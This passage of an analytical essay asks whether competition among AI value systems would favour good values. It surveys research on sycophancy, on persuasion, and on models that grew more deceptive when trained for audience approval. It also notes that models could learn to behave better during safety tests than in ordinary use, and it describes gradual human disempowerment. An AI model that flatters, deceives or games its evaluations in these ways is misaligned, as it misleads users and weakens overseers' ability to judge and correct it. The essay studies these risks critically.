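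A link that held in the past may also break when conditions change. Hendrycks mentions our appetite for sugar and fat, which helped people survive when food was scarce and now makes many people ill. If honest AI advisers prosper today because clients can check their work, their success is weak evidence of how they would do once the work became too complicated to check.

Hendrycks warns that if AIs can edit their own values, those that care about anything besides spreading will lose to those that care only about spreading. He calls this fitness convergence.

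One reply, which Assadi traces to Carl Shulman, is that an agent can spread without valuing spreading. A civilisation that loves music could build factories and spacecraft as fast as its rivals and make music later, once nobody could attack it. If it were patient enough, it would grow as fast as agents that wanted only to grow. The argument works only if the civilisation one day becomes secure and still loves music after a very long time spent building factories.

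If the reply succeeds, it removes Hendrycks's reason for expecting all other values to disappear, but it doesn't help the decentralist much. Patient agents who loved music would spread at the same rate as patient agents who loved cruelty, so the covariance between fitness and value would be zero. Competition would then preserve the initial mixture of values, and nobody could learn which were better by watching what spread.

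### Variation with a purpose

The second term of the Price equation can include any amount of deliberate redesign. This partly addresses the objection that comparing AI development with natural selection is misleading because engineers redesign AI systems deliberately.

Hendrycks answers that developers have less choice than it appears. If they change an AI mainly to keep up with their rivals, he thinks we can regard the result as natural selection even though a person made every decision. This goes too far. A dog breeder also has to sell puppies, but she can still refuse to breed from a dog that bites. Competition limits how often she can refuse, which is a question of degree, like the evaluators' weight in the example of the three lineages.

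Engineers can also aim at the wrong thing. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately designed software to pass official emissions tests by reducing a car's emissions during the tests and letting them rise again on the road. A developer who retrains an AI until it does well on a safety test may unintentionally train it to behave better during tests than in ordinary use.

Assadi thinks advanced AI may make it easier to keep good values once people have chosen them. AIs needn't age or die, they could correct errors in stored copies of their values, and people might be able to reset a system that had drifted. But these advantages protect a lineage only against changes during copying. The best lineage in the example copied itself perfectly and still shrank by a fifth each round, while the worst one grew by a fifth.

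## Whether AIs could do the judging themselves

In the example of the three lineages, evaluators who rewarded good values could make the best lineage grow, whether they were people or AIs. The liberal thinkers don't rule out AIs as judges either. Mill asks that competent judges know both of the lives they compare, Hayek's buyers need ends of their own and the freedom to refuse, and Nozick wrote about "rational creatures". If AIs can judge, a decentralist can accept everything Huxley and Hendrycks said about selection without judges and reply that competition among AIs would have its own judges.

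### What a participant would need

A woman who joins the common farm can tell us that life there is bad because it is bad for her. An AI could do the same only if it had a good of its own, meaning that things could go better or worse from its point of view. Having a goal isn't enough. A chess program pursues checkmate, but few people think losing is bad for it. Philosophers disagree about whether any AI has a good of its own. An AI without one could still count errors and complaints, but it could never discover, as Mill did at twenty, that a life is empty despite passing every outside test.

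A participant also has to be able to recognize flaws in its own values. Suppose a company trains the thrifty assistant to regard every saving as a success. After a year of cutting corners, the assistant reviews its work and approves. It would also have approved of worse work that saved more money, so its approval is no evidence of whether thrift was a good value to have. On Anderson's reading, Mill could reject Bentham's theory because it could not explain Mill's own breakdown and recovery. To do the same, an AI would need some sign that its life was going wrong and some standard besides the one its developers had given it.

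### One mind, two lives

A person can't live two lives from the start and then compare them, but copying seems to let an AI do so. For example, a company could copy an AI system and have one copy spend a year running a village library, where it talks to readers for as long as they like, while another spends the year running a parcel depot, where it has to work quickly. The company could then give both sets of memories to a third copy and ask which life it prefers.

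If the copies differ only in their memories, this comparison is fairer than any a human could make, because the same judge brings the same tastes to both years. (It is less clear that receiving the memory of a year amounts to having lived it.) But the company has varied only the work, not the values, so the third copy judges the library and the depot by the standards the original had on Monday.

To try out different values, the company would have to train each copy for its life, and that training would change how the copy judges. Suppose the library copy, now very patient, gives the library 9 out of 10 and the depot 4, while the depot copy gives the opposite scores. Each resembles the member who grew up on the common farm and never left. Counting votes would make things worse, because Mill lets the majority decide when competent judges disagree. A company that ran 3,000 depot copies and 1,000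 library copies would get a three-to-one vote for the depot.

A better test would borrow a design from medicine, where researchers give the same two drugs to two groups of patients in opposite orders. The company could retrain the library copy for the depot and the depot copy for the library, then question both. If each prefers whichever life it was trained for last, the preferences reflect the training. If both prefer the library, the order of training can't be the reason. But the original system might already have preferred libraries, or the company might have trained the copies more thoroughly for the library than for the depot, so we would want to repeat the test with systems from other developers.

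People change in the same way. Someone who moves from a city to a farm acquires farming tastes. But teachers have never had very precise control over their pupils. James Mill couldn't keep his son from reading Wordsworth, whereas a developer can leave Wordsworth's poems out of an AI's training data.

### What today's models report

Two findings from 2025 suggest how far current systems are from meeting these conditions. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between many pairs of outcomes. Larger models' choices came closer to fitting a single ranking, so these models have something like stable preferences, at least when researchers ask in one particular way. But in *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found that models' answers to questions about cultural values changed with the format of the question, and a model whose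 verdict on two lives changed in the same way wouldn't yet be comparing the lives.

The other finding is about self-knowledge. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, activated the internal pattern for a concept while a model was doing something unrelated, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. His *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. It almost never reported an injected thought when he had injected nothing.

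A positive report from such a model is therefore good evidence of an injected concept, but the lack of a report is only weak evidence that there isn't one. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that Lindsey had injected a concept should still put the chance at about 44% after the model reported nothing. The rate may have changed in the several newer models Anthropic has released since. In any case, noticing an injected concept is a much simpler task than noticing that one's values are making one's life worse.

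### Onlookers who want the same thing

An onlooker needs less than a participant does to learn from an experiment. The neighbours can learn from the farm even if it doesn't affect their own well-being, and an AI could read far more records of other trials than any neighbour could. A mathematical result also suggests that a varied group of onlookers may do better than a group of the most able ones.

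Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, describe a group whose members all try to maximise one value function, V. If they are designing engines, V(x) might be the fuel efficiency of design x. Each solver has her own way of describing the possible solutions and her own rule for deciding which to look at next. She stops when none of the alternatives she thinks of is better than her current solution. The group stops only at a solution that none of its members can improve.

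In their simulation, Hong and Page placed 2,000 points on a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. A solver with the rule (1, 4, 11) looked one step ahead, then four, then eleven, moving whenever it found a higher value. When it found nothing higher, the next solver took over from the same point. Over 50 trials, teams of the ten best individual solvers averaged 92.56, while teams of ten randomly chosen solvers averaged 94.53. The best solvers used similar rules, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

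Hong and Page also proved a theorem. Write x* for the single best solution and φ(x) for the point at which solver φ stops after starting from x. They assume that:

- no solver makes things worse, so V(φ(x)) ≥ V(x)
- every solver fails to reach x* from at least one starting point
- at every point except x*, at least one solver can move on
- one solver has a higher average score than all the others

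Then, with probability one, there are two numbers, N₁ and a larger N, such that N₁ randomly drawn solvers do better together than the N₁ individually best solvers out of N.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson thinks this theorem shows almost nothing. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, she explains the proof with six solvers and a die. Suppose you roll the die fifty times and take a copy of solver 1 for each one, a copy of solver 2 for each two, and so on. The fifty almost certainly include all six solvers, who together always find x*. If you instead roll 10,000 times and keep the best fifty solvers, they are almost certainly all copies of solver 1, who sometimes fails, and by assumption fifty copies do no better than one. So the theorem only shows that a group that always succeeds will beat a solver who doesn't.

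She also shows that the theorem is false as stated. If solutions b and c are equally good, one solver may move the group from b to c while another moves it back, so they never reach the better solution d. Ruling out ties fixes this. Thompson thinks the simulation shows the well-known benefits of randomness. When she chose teams to be as diverse as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, those teams did worse than the median of 200 random teams. A replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, likewise concludes that the models give no reliable evidence about whether or when diversity beats ability.

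One of Thompson's objections to the theorem has less force for AI. She points out that an employer can't choose among thousands of clones of six applicants, so the theorem is no guide to hiring. But an AI company can make ten thousand copies of its best model, and an industry that uses only those copies may get stuck wherever that model does. The assumption that extra copies add nothing is still too strong, because people can give copies of a language model different instructions and divide the work among them. Still, a decentralist can reasonably prefer several lineages to one to reduce the risk of getting stuck, as long as all of them are trying to solve the same problem.

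### Onlookers who want different things

But competing value systems don't share a V. Suppose a clinic takes advice from the thrifty lineage and then the protective one. The thrifty AI shortens appointments from fifteen minutes to eight because shorter ones are cheaper. The protective AI lengthens them again because doctors miss fewer illnesses in fifteen minutes. Each change improves the clinic by the adviser's own standard, yet the clinic ends up where it started. Thompson's two solvers move between b and c in a similar way, but ruling out ties won't stop the clinic's cycle.

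The philosopher Gerald Gaus used Hong and Page's model in *The Tyranny of the Ideal* (2016), his book on the search for a just society, but dropped the assumption that everyone agrees on what is valuable. In a reply to commentators, Gaus (2018) accepts that people who share a view of justice tend to get stuck at arrangements they can't see how to improve, and that people with other views may see how. He calls this the Fundamental Diversity Insight.

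*The Complexity of a Diverse Moral Order* (Gaus 2018) gives an example in which two teams are trying to improve a product that has five possible versions. The first team ranks the versions by how similar they seem to version 1, in the order 2, 3, 4, 5. It tries version 2 and likes it, finds 3 worse and 4 worse still, and gives up. The second team classifies the versions differently and sees 5 as a small variation on 2, so it tries 5 and finds it a great improvement. The first team can now adopt version 5 without having thought of it, but only if it also rates version 5 highly.

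Gaus thinks we can't take this last condition for granted in most moral and political disputes. People who classify the world differently may disagree about value even if they accept the same principles. For example, two people may agree that killing a person is wrong and still disagree about abortion, because only one of them believes an embryo has a soul.

This leads to what he calls the Fundamental Diversity Dilemma. A radically different outlook may have the most to teach us, but it is also the hardest for us to understand or take seriously. A militant atheist who thinks religion is a kind of dementia won't study an evangelical's discoveries about how to live. Likewise, the thrifty lineage could have a complete record of the protective lineage's successes and regard them all as unnecessary expenses.

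Gaus answers that ideas can travel through intermediaries. The evangelical may listen to a Catholic scientist, who talks to a broad-minded secular scientist, whom the atheist is willing to listen to. AI lineages might form such chains too, and AIs could pass along ideas much faster than people do. But each link passes on only what it finds valuable, and a chain breaks if competition removes the lineages in the middle. A cap on copying might therefore help AIs learn from one another by preserving the intermediaries.

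Some knowledge can pass between lineages even without a chain. Gaus cites Page's theorem that the squared error of a group's average prediction is never larger than the average squared error of its members' predictions. Suppose three lineages predict that the eight-minute appointments will harm 10, 20 and 60 of 1,000 patients, and the true number is 24. Their average prediction, 30, has a squared error of 36, while their individual squared errors average about 503. The lineage that predicted 20 was closer, but nobody could have known beforehand which one to trust. The lineages could all use the average forecast if they count the same things as harm, though they would still disagree about how many harmed patients to accept in exchange for a cheaper clinic.

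AIs with different values can also bargain. Barrett (2025), in *What Can We Learn from the Diversity Trumps Ability Theorem?*, agrees that the theorem doesn't literally apply in realistic cases, but thinks critics have overlooked a mechanism he calls "baton-passing". This mechanism also works in bargaining between parties who don't share values. The thrifty AI and the protective AI might each propose changes to the clinic until they reach a plan that both prefer to the present one, say eight minutes for repeat prescriptions and twenty for new symptoms. But neither AI would have learned that its values were wrong.

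### Judges much cleverer than we are

The case for AI judges gets stronger if AIs come to do things that people can't understand. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer illustrates the difficulty by putting humans in the position of the AI. He supposes that ants had somehow been able to make humans serve their interests, and writes seven short memoirs by such humans.

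In the first, humans build bridges for the ants and spear anteaters, but they never study disease and can't help when the colonies start dying. In the second, humans get so much satisfaction from killing anteaters that they breed anteaters on vast farms and release them beside the colonies. The ants can't object because they can't understand what an anteater farm is. In other memoirs, the ants are safer but get much less help. Humans who may only give information can't explain infection to an ant, and humans who may act only in ways an ant would recognise can't use an antifungal.

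The last two memoirs give humans more freedom. In one, humans take over other planets to protect the ants on Earth, whose hills are sacred and must never change. In the other, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences debates what ants would want if they understood physics, and concludes that some would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light.

Conitzer concludes that many current ideas about aligning AI fall short if AI becomes as far beyond us as we are beyond ants. He thinks they may still be valuable for more modest systems, and he doesn't consider aligning the more advanced ones hopeless. In his view, much depends on moral realism, the claim that there are facts about right and wrong. If there are, a superintelligent AI is more likely than we are to discover them, and we might feel more comfortable leaving decisions to it. If there aren't, we have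 less reason for comfort. He declines to argue for or against giving AIs their freedom.

His thought experiment is also relevant to who should judge a contest between such systems. If two human societies competed to look after the ants, the ants could compare the food and perhaps the number of anteaters, but not the medical research. People judging two superintelligent lineages might likewise be able to compare only the effects they could recognise. That is a good reason to want help from AIs, but the Council shows that even well-meaning helpers can go wrong. Conitzer suggests that if the Council decided simply to maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain, it would be relying more on its own view of what is good for ants than on anything the ants want.

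Moral realism wouldn't remove this worry entirely. Conitzer asks whether we would accept the answer if the right thing to do turned out to be letting humanity gradually die out and filling the universe with a society of lizards.

### Whether the winners can vouch for the contest

Someone who wants AIs to judge can argue that excluding them merely favours our own species. If an AI's life can go well or badly for it, and it has lived by certain values, ignoring its testimony is like asking only former slave owners how free labour is going. Being human doesn't qualify a person to judge a life she has never lived or a plan she can't understand. Hanson would add that each generation has left its descendants free to judge by standards it might have disliked.

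The opposing argument is that AIs produced by a contest between value systems can't reliably judge its result. Suppose one lineage of AIs wins and its members then assess the values they inherited. They would be likely to approve of those values even if the values were bad. If 99% of lineages with good values and 98% of lineages with bad values would approve of themselves, someone who was 50% confident that the winner's values were good should become only 50.3% confident on learning that the winner approves. Approval from an outside judge who approves of 80% of good value systems and 20% of bad ones should raise that person's confidence from 50% to 80%.

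A defender of AI judges can reply that the same objection applies to humans. Our moral sense is also the product of a contest, shaped by evolution and culture, so perhaps we can't vouch for ourselves either. This is a good reason to be suspicious of our own approval of how human evolution turned out. But people judging a contest between AI lineages wouldn't have inherited their standards from the winning lineage, and neither would an AI from outside the contest.

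So the two arguments conflict less than they seem to. The partiality charge is right that being human doesn't make someone a good judge, and the argument about inheritance gives a reason to want judges who didn't get their standards from the winner. An AI could meet that condition, while a person whom the thrifty lineage had tutored since she was five might not. At present, though, the competing companies train their own systems, including how they talk about themselves, so an AI's approval of its own lineage is weak evidence. Its disapproval would be stronger evidence, because hardly anyone would have trained it to disapprove. In the example above, if the winner condemned its own values, the probability that they were good would fall from 50% to 33%.

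People may also deserve a say because they have to live with the outcome, even if they aren't the best judges. Tenants have a stake in whether their building is sound, for example, even though a surveyor knows more about it. This is an argument about fairness, and an AI with interests of its own could make it too. But the decentralist's objection to a cap on copying is about learning which values are better, and the fairness argument doesn't show that human judges would learn more.

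AIs could be judged by a distant ancestor, which has never been possible for humans. Carlsmith asks what the ancient Greeks would make of our values, but we can't show them and find out. A developer could keep the founder of an AI lineage unchanged, show it what its descendants had become after a hundred rounds of competition, and ask what it thought. Competition would not have shaped the founder's values, but the founder would still judge by the values it started with. If it was horrified, someone would have to decide whether the descendants had got worse or the founder had been wrong.

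## Whether people can still steer competition among AIs

People could steer a contest between AI value systems by choosing which AIs to use, as long as their choices reward what they value and continue to affect which AIs multiply. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) makes the best formal case for this, showing that a person can sometimes do almost as well with several AIs that don't share her aims as with one that does.

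### Several biased advisers

In their model, a human called Alice must choose an action without knowing some fact about the world. Several AIs have information about that fact, and each has its own preferences about what she does. The AIs' developers first commit to how their AIs will talk to her, much as a company finalizes an AI model before releasing it. Alice sees how each AI behaves, consults them and then acts.

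One of their examples is a doctor who consults medical AIs, each of which favours a particular company's drugs. Suppose the payoffs for one patient are:

| Treatment | Doctor | AI X | AI Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Drug Y | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The doctor cares only about the patient, so she should prescribe drug Y. AI X also wants the patient to recover, but it cares more about selling drug X. Neither AI X nor its competitor has the doctor's preferences, but the average of their payoffs equals hers because each company's gain from a sale is the other's loss.

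Collina and colleagues call the general condition market alignment. It holds if there are weights wᵢ, none of them negative and together adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action a and every state of the world y:

|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

Here Uᵢ is the payoff to AI i, u is Alice's payoff, and ε is the largest gap between her preferences and the weighted mix. Geometrically, her preferences lie close to the convex hull of the AIs' preferences, the set of all their weighted averages.

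The proof is easiest to follow in the version where Alice tests all the AIs and then signs up with the best one. If she is doing worse than she would with a perfectly aligned AI, any of the others could get her to sign up by behaving as the aligned one would. When her payoff is a weighted average of theirs, a change that helps her must also help at least one of them, and that AI will make the change. So in any Nash equilibrium, where no AI gains by changing its behaviour alone, Alice gets at most 2ε less than she would with the aligned AI. If the aligned AI would give her 0.90 and ε is 0.03, she gets at least 0.84.

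Collina and colleagues prove similar results for a user who consults every AI before each decision. She gets the same guarantee if a single aligned AI could have told her the best action. She also does nearly as well as possible if she merely tends to pick better actions over worse ones, although this result requires further assumptions about how her information overlaps with the AIs'.

They then tested whether suitable mixes exist. In the first test, a language model told to judge like an ordinary person scored 1,000 moral scenarios. Its scores stood in for the human's values, and 100 rewordings of its instructions stood in for the AIs. The best mix had about 52% less squared error than the best single AI. For films, where the target was real people's average ratings, the best mix had 71% to 75% less error, depending on the method, though a simple average of the AIs' ratings did worse than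 the best single AI. In opinion polls, mixes of nine language models' answers came closer to individual Americans' answers than any one model did. In small simulated markets of up to six AIs, the user never did worse than the theory predicted, and usually did much better when a second AI joined the first.

The researchers found the best weights by using the human's own answers, which is a fair way to test whether a good mix exists. Alice can benefit from competition without knowing the weights, but she must use the AIs optimally and draw the right conclusions from what they tell her. Collina and colleagues acknowledge this requirement and also that their model gives each user a single set of preferences.

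Competition can't correct a bias that all the AIs share. Suppose the patient would do best with no drug, an option worth 0.7 to the doctor but only 0.2 to each AI. Both AIs rank this option last, so every weighted mix of their values ranks it last too. They may compete over which drug she prescribes, but neither gains by telling her not to prescribe one.

The AIs also keep their own values. The AI advising the doctor still cares more about sales than about her patient, but it gives her good advice because it would otherwise lose her to a rival. The result is therefore a strong argument for competition among products, much like Hayek's argument about markets, but it doesn't support the claim that better value systems spread.

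### How different the competitors are

Even if developers share no commercial bias, their AIs may fall short of users' values because training is imperfect. Collina and colleagues show that such errors tend to cancel out if there are enough AIs, each AI's error is independent of the others', and their preferences match Alice's on average. To get within ε of her preferences with probability at least 1 − δ, it is enough to have more than this many AIs:

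[ln(2 × actions × states) − ln δ] ÷ 2ε²

With ten actions, ten states, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives 415 AIs. This is a sufficient number, not the minimum, so fewer might be enough. But only a handful of companies develop the leading models, and those models' errors may not be independent.

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar different models' answers are. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests from real conversations, such as a request for a motto, and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. On a scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, models from the rival companies DeepSeek and OpenAI both wrote the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our".

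These scores are hard to interpret because two answers to the same request are bound to have something in common. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that answers to one request typically scored 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas. Between 20% and 32% of such pairs scored above 0.8, a threshold Jiang and colleagues had used as a sign of convergence. The original study's pairs passed that threshold two to three times as often, so some of the effect remains. Of 750 new metaphors about time, 80.5% compared time to a river, but some compared it to a pickpocket or a glacier. Neither team collected human answers, so we don't know how often people would have chosen a river.

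Similar metaphors don't show that models have similar values. Two assistants could both call time a river but disagree about whether to lie to a client. Shared mistakes matter more to someone comparing AIs. Suppose three medical assistants each miss 10% of dangerous drug combinations. If their errors are independent, all three will miss the same combination only 0.1% of the time, and disagreement among them will usually alert the doctor to a miss. If they learned from the same flawed data, all three could miss the same 10%, and comparing their answers wouldn't reveal those mistakes. Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data and training on other models' output may explain the similarity they found, but they haven't established the cause.

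### What wins an audience

Alice judges AIs by how well they serve her, but real audiences often see only what an AI tells them. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) studied what happens when developers train models to win over such an audience. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B, write two versions of each product pitch, election statement and news post. Another model simulated 20 people with different personalities, who each commented on both versions and picked one. El and Zou then trained each writing model on the versions that most of the audience preferred. The more successful of their two methods also trained the model to predict the audience's comments.

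A separate model compared the messages with the original product descriptions, biographies and articles, to look for falsehoods. With the more successful method, the results were:

| Writer and task | Contests won against its untrained version | False messages before training | False messages after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
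| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, news posts | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Llama, news posts | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Falsehoods became more common in five of the six cases, even though El and Zou had told the models to be truthful. In the sixth, Llama's news posts became more truthful as they became more popular. El and Zou also report more populist rhetoric in the election statements and more encouragement of harmful behaviour in the news posts. The largest figure in their summary, a 188.6% increase in disinformation, comes from Qwen's news posts, where falsehoods rose from 1.7% to 4.8%.

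The sales figures also suggest that the audience mostly rewarded something other than falsehoods, perhaps livelier writing. Training Llama added about six wins per hundred contests, but only about one false pitch per three hundred. Even if every additional false pitch had turned a defeat into a victory, falsehoods would account for only about a twentieth of the improvement. The audience didn't penalise falsehoods either, and couldn't have, because it saw only the pitches. El and Zou also showed real people pairs of Llama's pitches and asked which would make them likelier to buy, not which was accurate. People chose the trained model's version 520 times out of 925.

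A decentralist can reply that real customers find out more after they buy. In one example, Qwen or Llama advertised a watch case as silicone, though silicone wasn't in the description. A buyer who received a hard plastic case could return it and warn others. But in another example, a trained model writing a news post raised a bombing's death toll from 78 to 80, and few readers would discover the error.

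In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, caused a similar problem with real users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Among other changes, OpenAI had started to use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users as a reward in training. It believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

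Before the release, most of OpenAI's tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, and OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. The company released the update because of the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong.

The users may have reported their reactions accurately. Someone who compares two answers for a minute can tell which is more pleasant, but the harm from flattery may only appear months later, after she has taken bad advice that felt like encouragement. People did correct this mistake. OpenAI started releasing the update on a Thursday and began withdrawing it the following Monday, without relying on customers to leave. Its staff judged the model by standards other than popularity, it still had the old version, and it controlled the copies that ChatGPT's users were talking to.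 At about that time, 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

### Judges whom the competitors can persuade

AIs can also influence the people judging them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AIs with human persuaders in written conversations about British policy issues. The people they tried to persuade rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, members of the public raised agreement by 4.7 points and elite debaters raised it by 8.3. The AIs raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, spent about eight hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

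The debaters didn't improve significantly when the researchers coached them using the AI that had beaten them. The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a person. Unrestricted AIs made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, while the restricted one made about 12. The total number of claims predicted a conversation's persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also very bad at spotting inaccuracy. Their sense that someone had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with how much of what they were told was false.

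In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7p, while talking to an AI raised it by about 21p.

These effects faded. Among participants contacted again five to ten months after the policy experiments, the AIs' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the fundraising experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

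The results suggest a problem for people choosing between AIs, although nobody in these experiments was doing so. If a user asks her assistant whether she should switch to a competitor, it can give her thirty reasons to stay before she has checked the first. A rival could give her thirty reasons to leave, and Hackenburg and colleagues think that persuasive AI could leave people better informed if what it tells them is accurate. But they warn that even if both sides can use the best systems, developers could influence the result by deciding which positions their models will argue for. It is reassuring that the effect of a single conversation faded, but an assistant that talks to her every day can repeat its arguments.

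### Whether human choices keep their weight

A customer's judgement affects which AIs multiply only if the AIs' owners lose something when she leaves. In 2025 Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argued that people could lose this kind of influence a little at a time, without any AI seizing power, a process they call gradual disempowerment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) explains that they expect it in several areas of life. Businesses would replace human workers and then human decision-makers. AI-generated material would change the culture, perhaps by exploiting people's weaknesses. Governments run by AI might work efficiently but give citizens no real part in them. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) quotes their description of people who are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes".

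Each step could be sensible on its own. Suppose a hospital lets an AI take over its appointments, then its purchasing, then its staffing. Every change saves money, but ten years later no manager remembers enough about running a hospital to tell whether the AI does it well. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) predicts that, at an earlier stage, people working with AI assistants will outcompete people working alone. If the people with assistants have already stopped exercising their own judgement, important work may increasingly reflect values that the people doing it don't hold.

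Human influence could also shrink without anyone giving it up. Suppose people provide 60% of the spending that determines which AIs multiply, and AIs buying for their own purposes provide 40%. If human spending stays constant while AI spending quadruples, the human share falls to 27%, just below the 2/7 that the evaluators needed in the three-lineage example. Average value now falls, even though people are no poorer and judge as well as before.

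David Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of Kulveit's co-authors, also claims that liberal states arose because they needed their citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI by the token, similarly argues that if AI replaces people as the main source of economic growth, governments will need citizens' support less and will have less reason to respond to them. It compares this with states that depend mainly on oil revenue, and says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on their citizens. But Saudis and Omanis can't vote their rulers out, which is more relevant here.

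Some older history supports Duvenaud. According to a Cato Institute review of the political scientist David Stasavage's history of democracy, governors in colonial America had to consult the colonists because labour was scarce, the colonists could leave for the plentiful land elsewhere, and the governors had no bureaucracy to control them with. But when the Islamic caliphs conquered Iraq, they inherited a well-functioning state and could soon rule without assemblies. An AI that does the work of a civil service might likewise let future rulers govern without consulting people.

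But a ruler's need for people isn't enough to make them free. Virginia's planters needed the labour of enslaved people but gave them no say. Free colonists could refuse to work or go elsewhere, while enslaved people who tried to do so faced violence. Rulers seem instead to share power with people who can withhold something the rulers need. This makes Duvenaud's worry more precise, because with AI, people could remain free to refuse to work without hurting rulers by doing so.

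Critics can point to countries such as Norway and Botswana, which earn a great deal from natural resources and have kept inclusive institutions. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, which suggests that institutions can survive after a state finds another source of income. Many democracies also protect pensioners well, even though few employers need them, partly because pensioners vote. Goldstein and Salib rely on the same voting power when they hope that people who lose their jobs will demand redistribution.

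These examples show that people can keep political power without being economically essential. However, the Norwegian government still needs Norwegians as police officers, soldiers and clerks, any of whom could refuse an order to cancel an election. No state has yet been able to replace all of these workers, so the examples are only weak evidence of what would happen if one could. They do give a reason to protect people's influence while governments still need them. For this reason, *Position* recommends introducing taxes on AI early. But a state funded by those taxes might come to resemble one funded by oil, so citizens would also need a say in how it spent the money.

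### Arrangements that keep people judging

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people have lost, preventing AI from gaining too much, and strengthening human influence. One way to do this with competing value systems is to keep trials reversible. A law could require a company to release a new system in stages (to 1% of its users, then 10%, then everyone), keep the previous version ready, and remain able to withdraw every copy of the new one.

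This rule protects people's ability to correct mistakes after they have seen the results. But it delays good systems along with bad ones, and a month's wait won't reveal harm that takes a year to appear. An organisation may also come to depend on a system so heavily that nobody dares to withdraw it. The rule would prohibit publishing a model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run it, because nobody can recall them afterwards. Some decentralists would object strongly, since they regard open models as a protection against central control. Whoever has the power to recall systems could also use it to withdraw an AI for saying something true but embarrassing.

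A limit on copying protects variety and slows the growth of AI spending relative to human spending. If no lineage may make up more than 20% of all copies, there must be at least five lineages. But a company that has reached the limit may have to turn customers away. The regulator would also have to count copies by descent, not by brand. Otherwise, five companies could each train an assistant from the same base model and stay below 20%, while all five assistants had the same faults. Counting by descent would require developers to disclose where their models came from, which many would prefer to keep secret.

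People also need a real choice among providers. A company can treat its users worse if leaving is hard, as with Anna's move from the mining town. The law could let users take their records and an assistant's memory of them to a competitor, and independent testers could publish comparisons that ordinary people understand. These measures would make it easier to switch, but they would cost companies some money. They would also put privacy at some risk, since the records may contain very personal things.

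Making it easier to switch assistants also gives companies more reason to make a good immediate impression, which is the kind of pressure that produced flattery and falsehoods. One answer is to ask users to judge a system six months after they started using it, when they have seen more of its consequences. Mill would want some of them to have used a rival system for about as long. These ratings would be better evidence than a thumbs-up, but they might arrive after the company had replaced the system.

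Slowing AIs down might help in debates where persuasion matters most, such as election campaigns. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, an AI that had to write at a human pace was no more persuasive than the coached debaters. A speed limit would give people more time to think about each claim, but they would also get less information from an accurate AI, and the limit would be hard to enforce in private conversations.

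Joel Leibo and his co-authors propose a broader arrangement, which they compare to a patchwork quilt. They doubt that reasonable people would eventually agree on a single ethics, so they don't want developers to align every AI with one. Several overlapping bodies would share authority, and different communities would adapt AI systems to their own norms and revise those norms over time. For example, a hospice might want an assistant that lets a dying patient avoid the subject of death, while a court would want one that never leaves out a relevant fact.

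A patchwork leaves decisions to people who know the local circumstances, and lets each community see how others are doing. If one adopts a bad standard, its neighbours needn't suffer from it. But a small town may not have the expertise to evaluate an AI, and may accept whatever its supplier recommends. A community can also use its norms against its own minorities, who then need a right to leave, which Nozick wanted a central authority to enforce.

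Competition between communities could also undermine the arrangement. A town that requires a doctor to review each of its AI's diagnoses may pay more for health care than a neighbour that has stopped checking. If businesses and taxpayers then move to the cheaper town, the careful one will come under pressure to stop checking too. To prevent this, every community would have to agree to some common rules on human review and on copying, despite their other differences.
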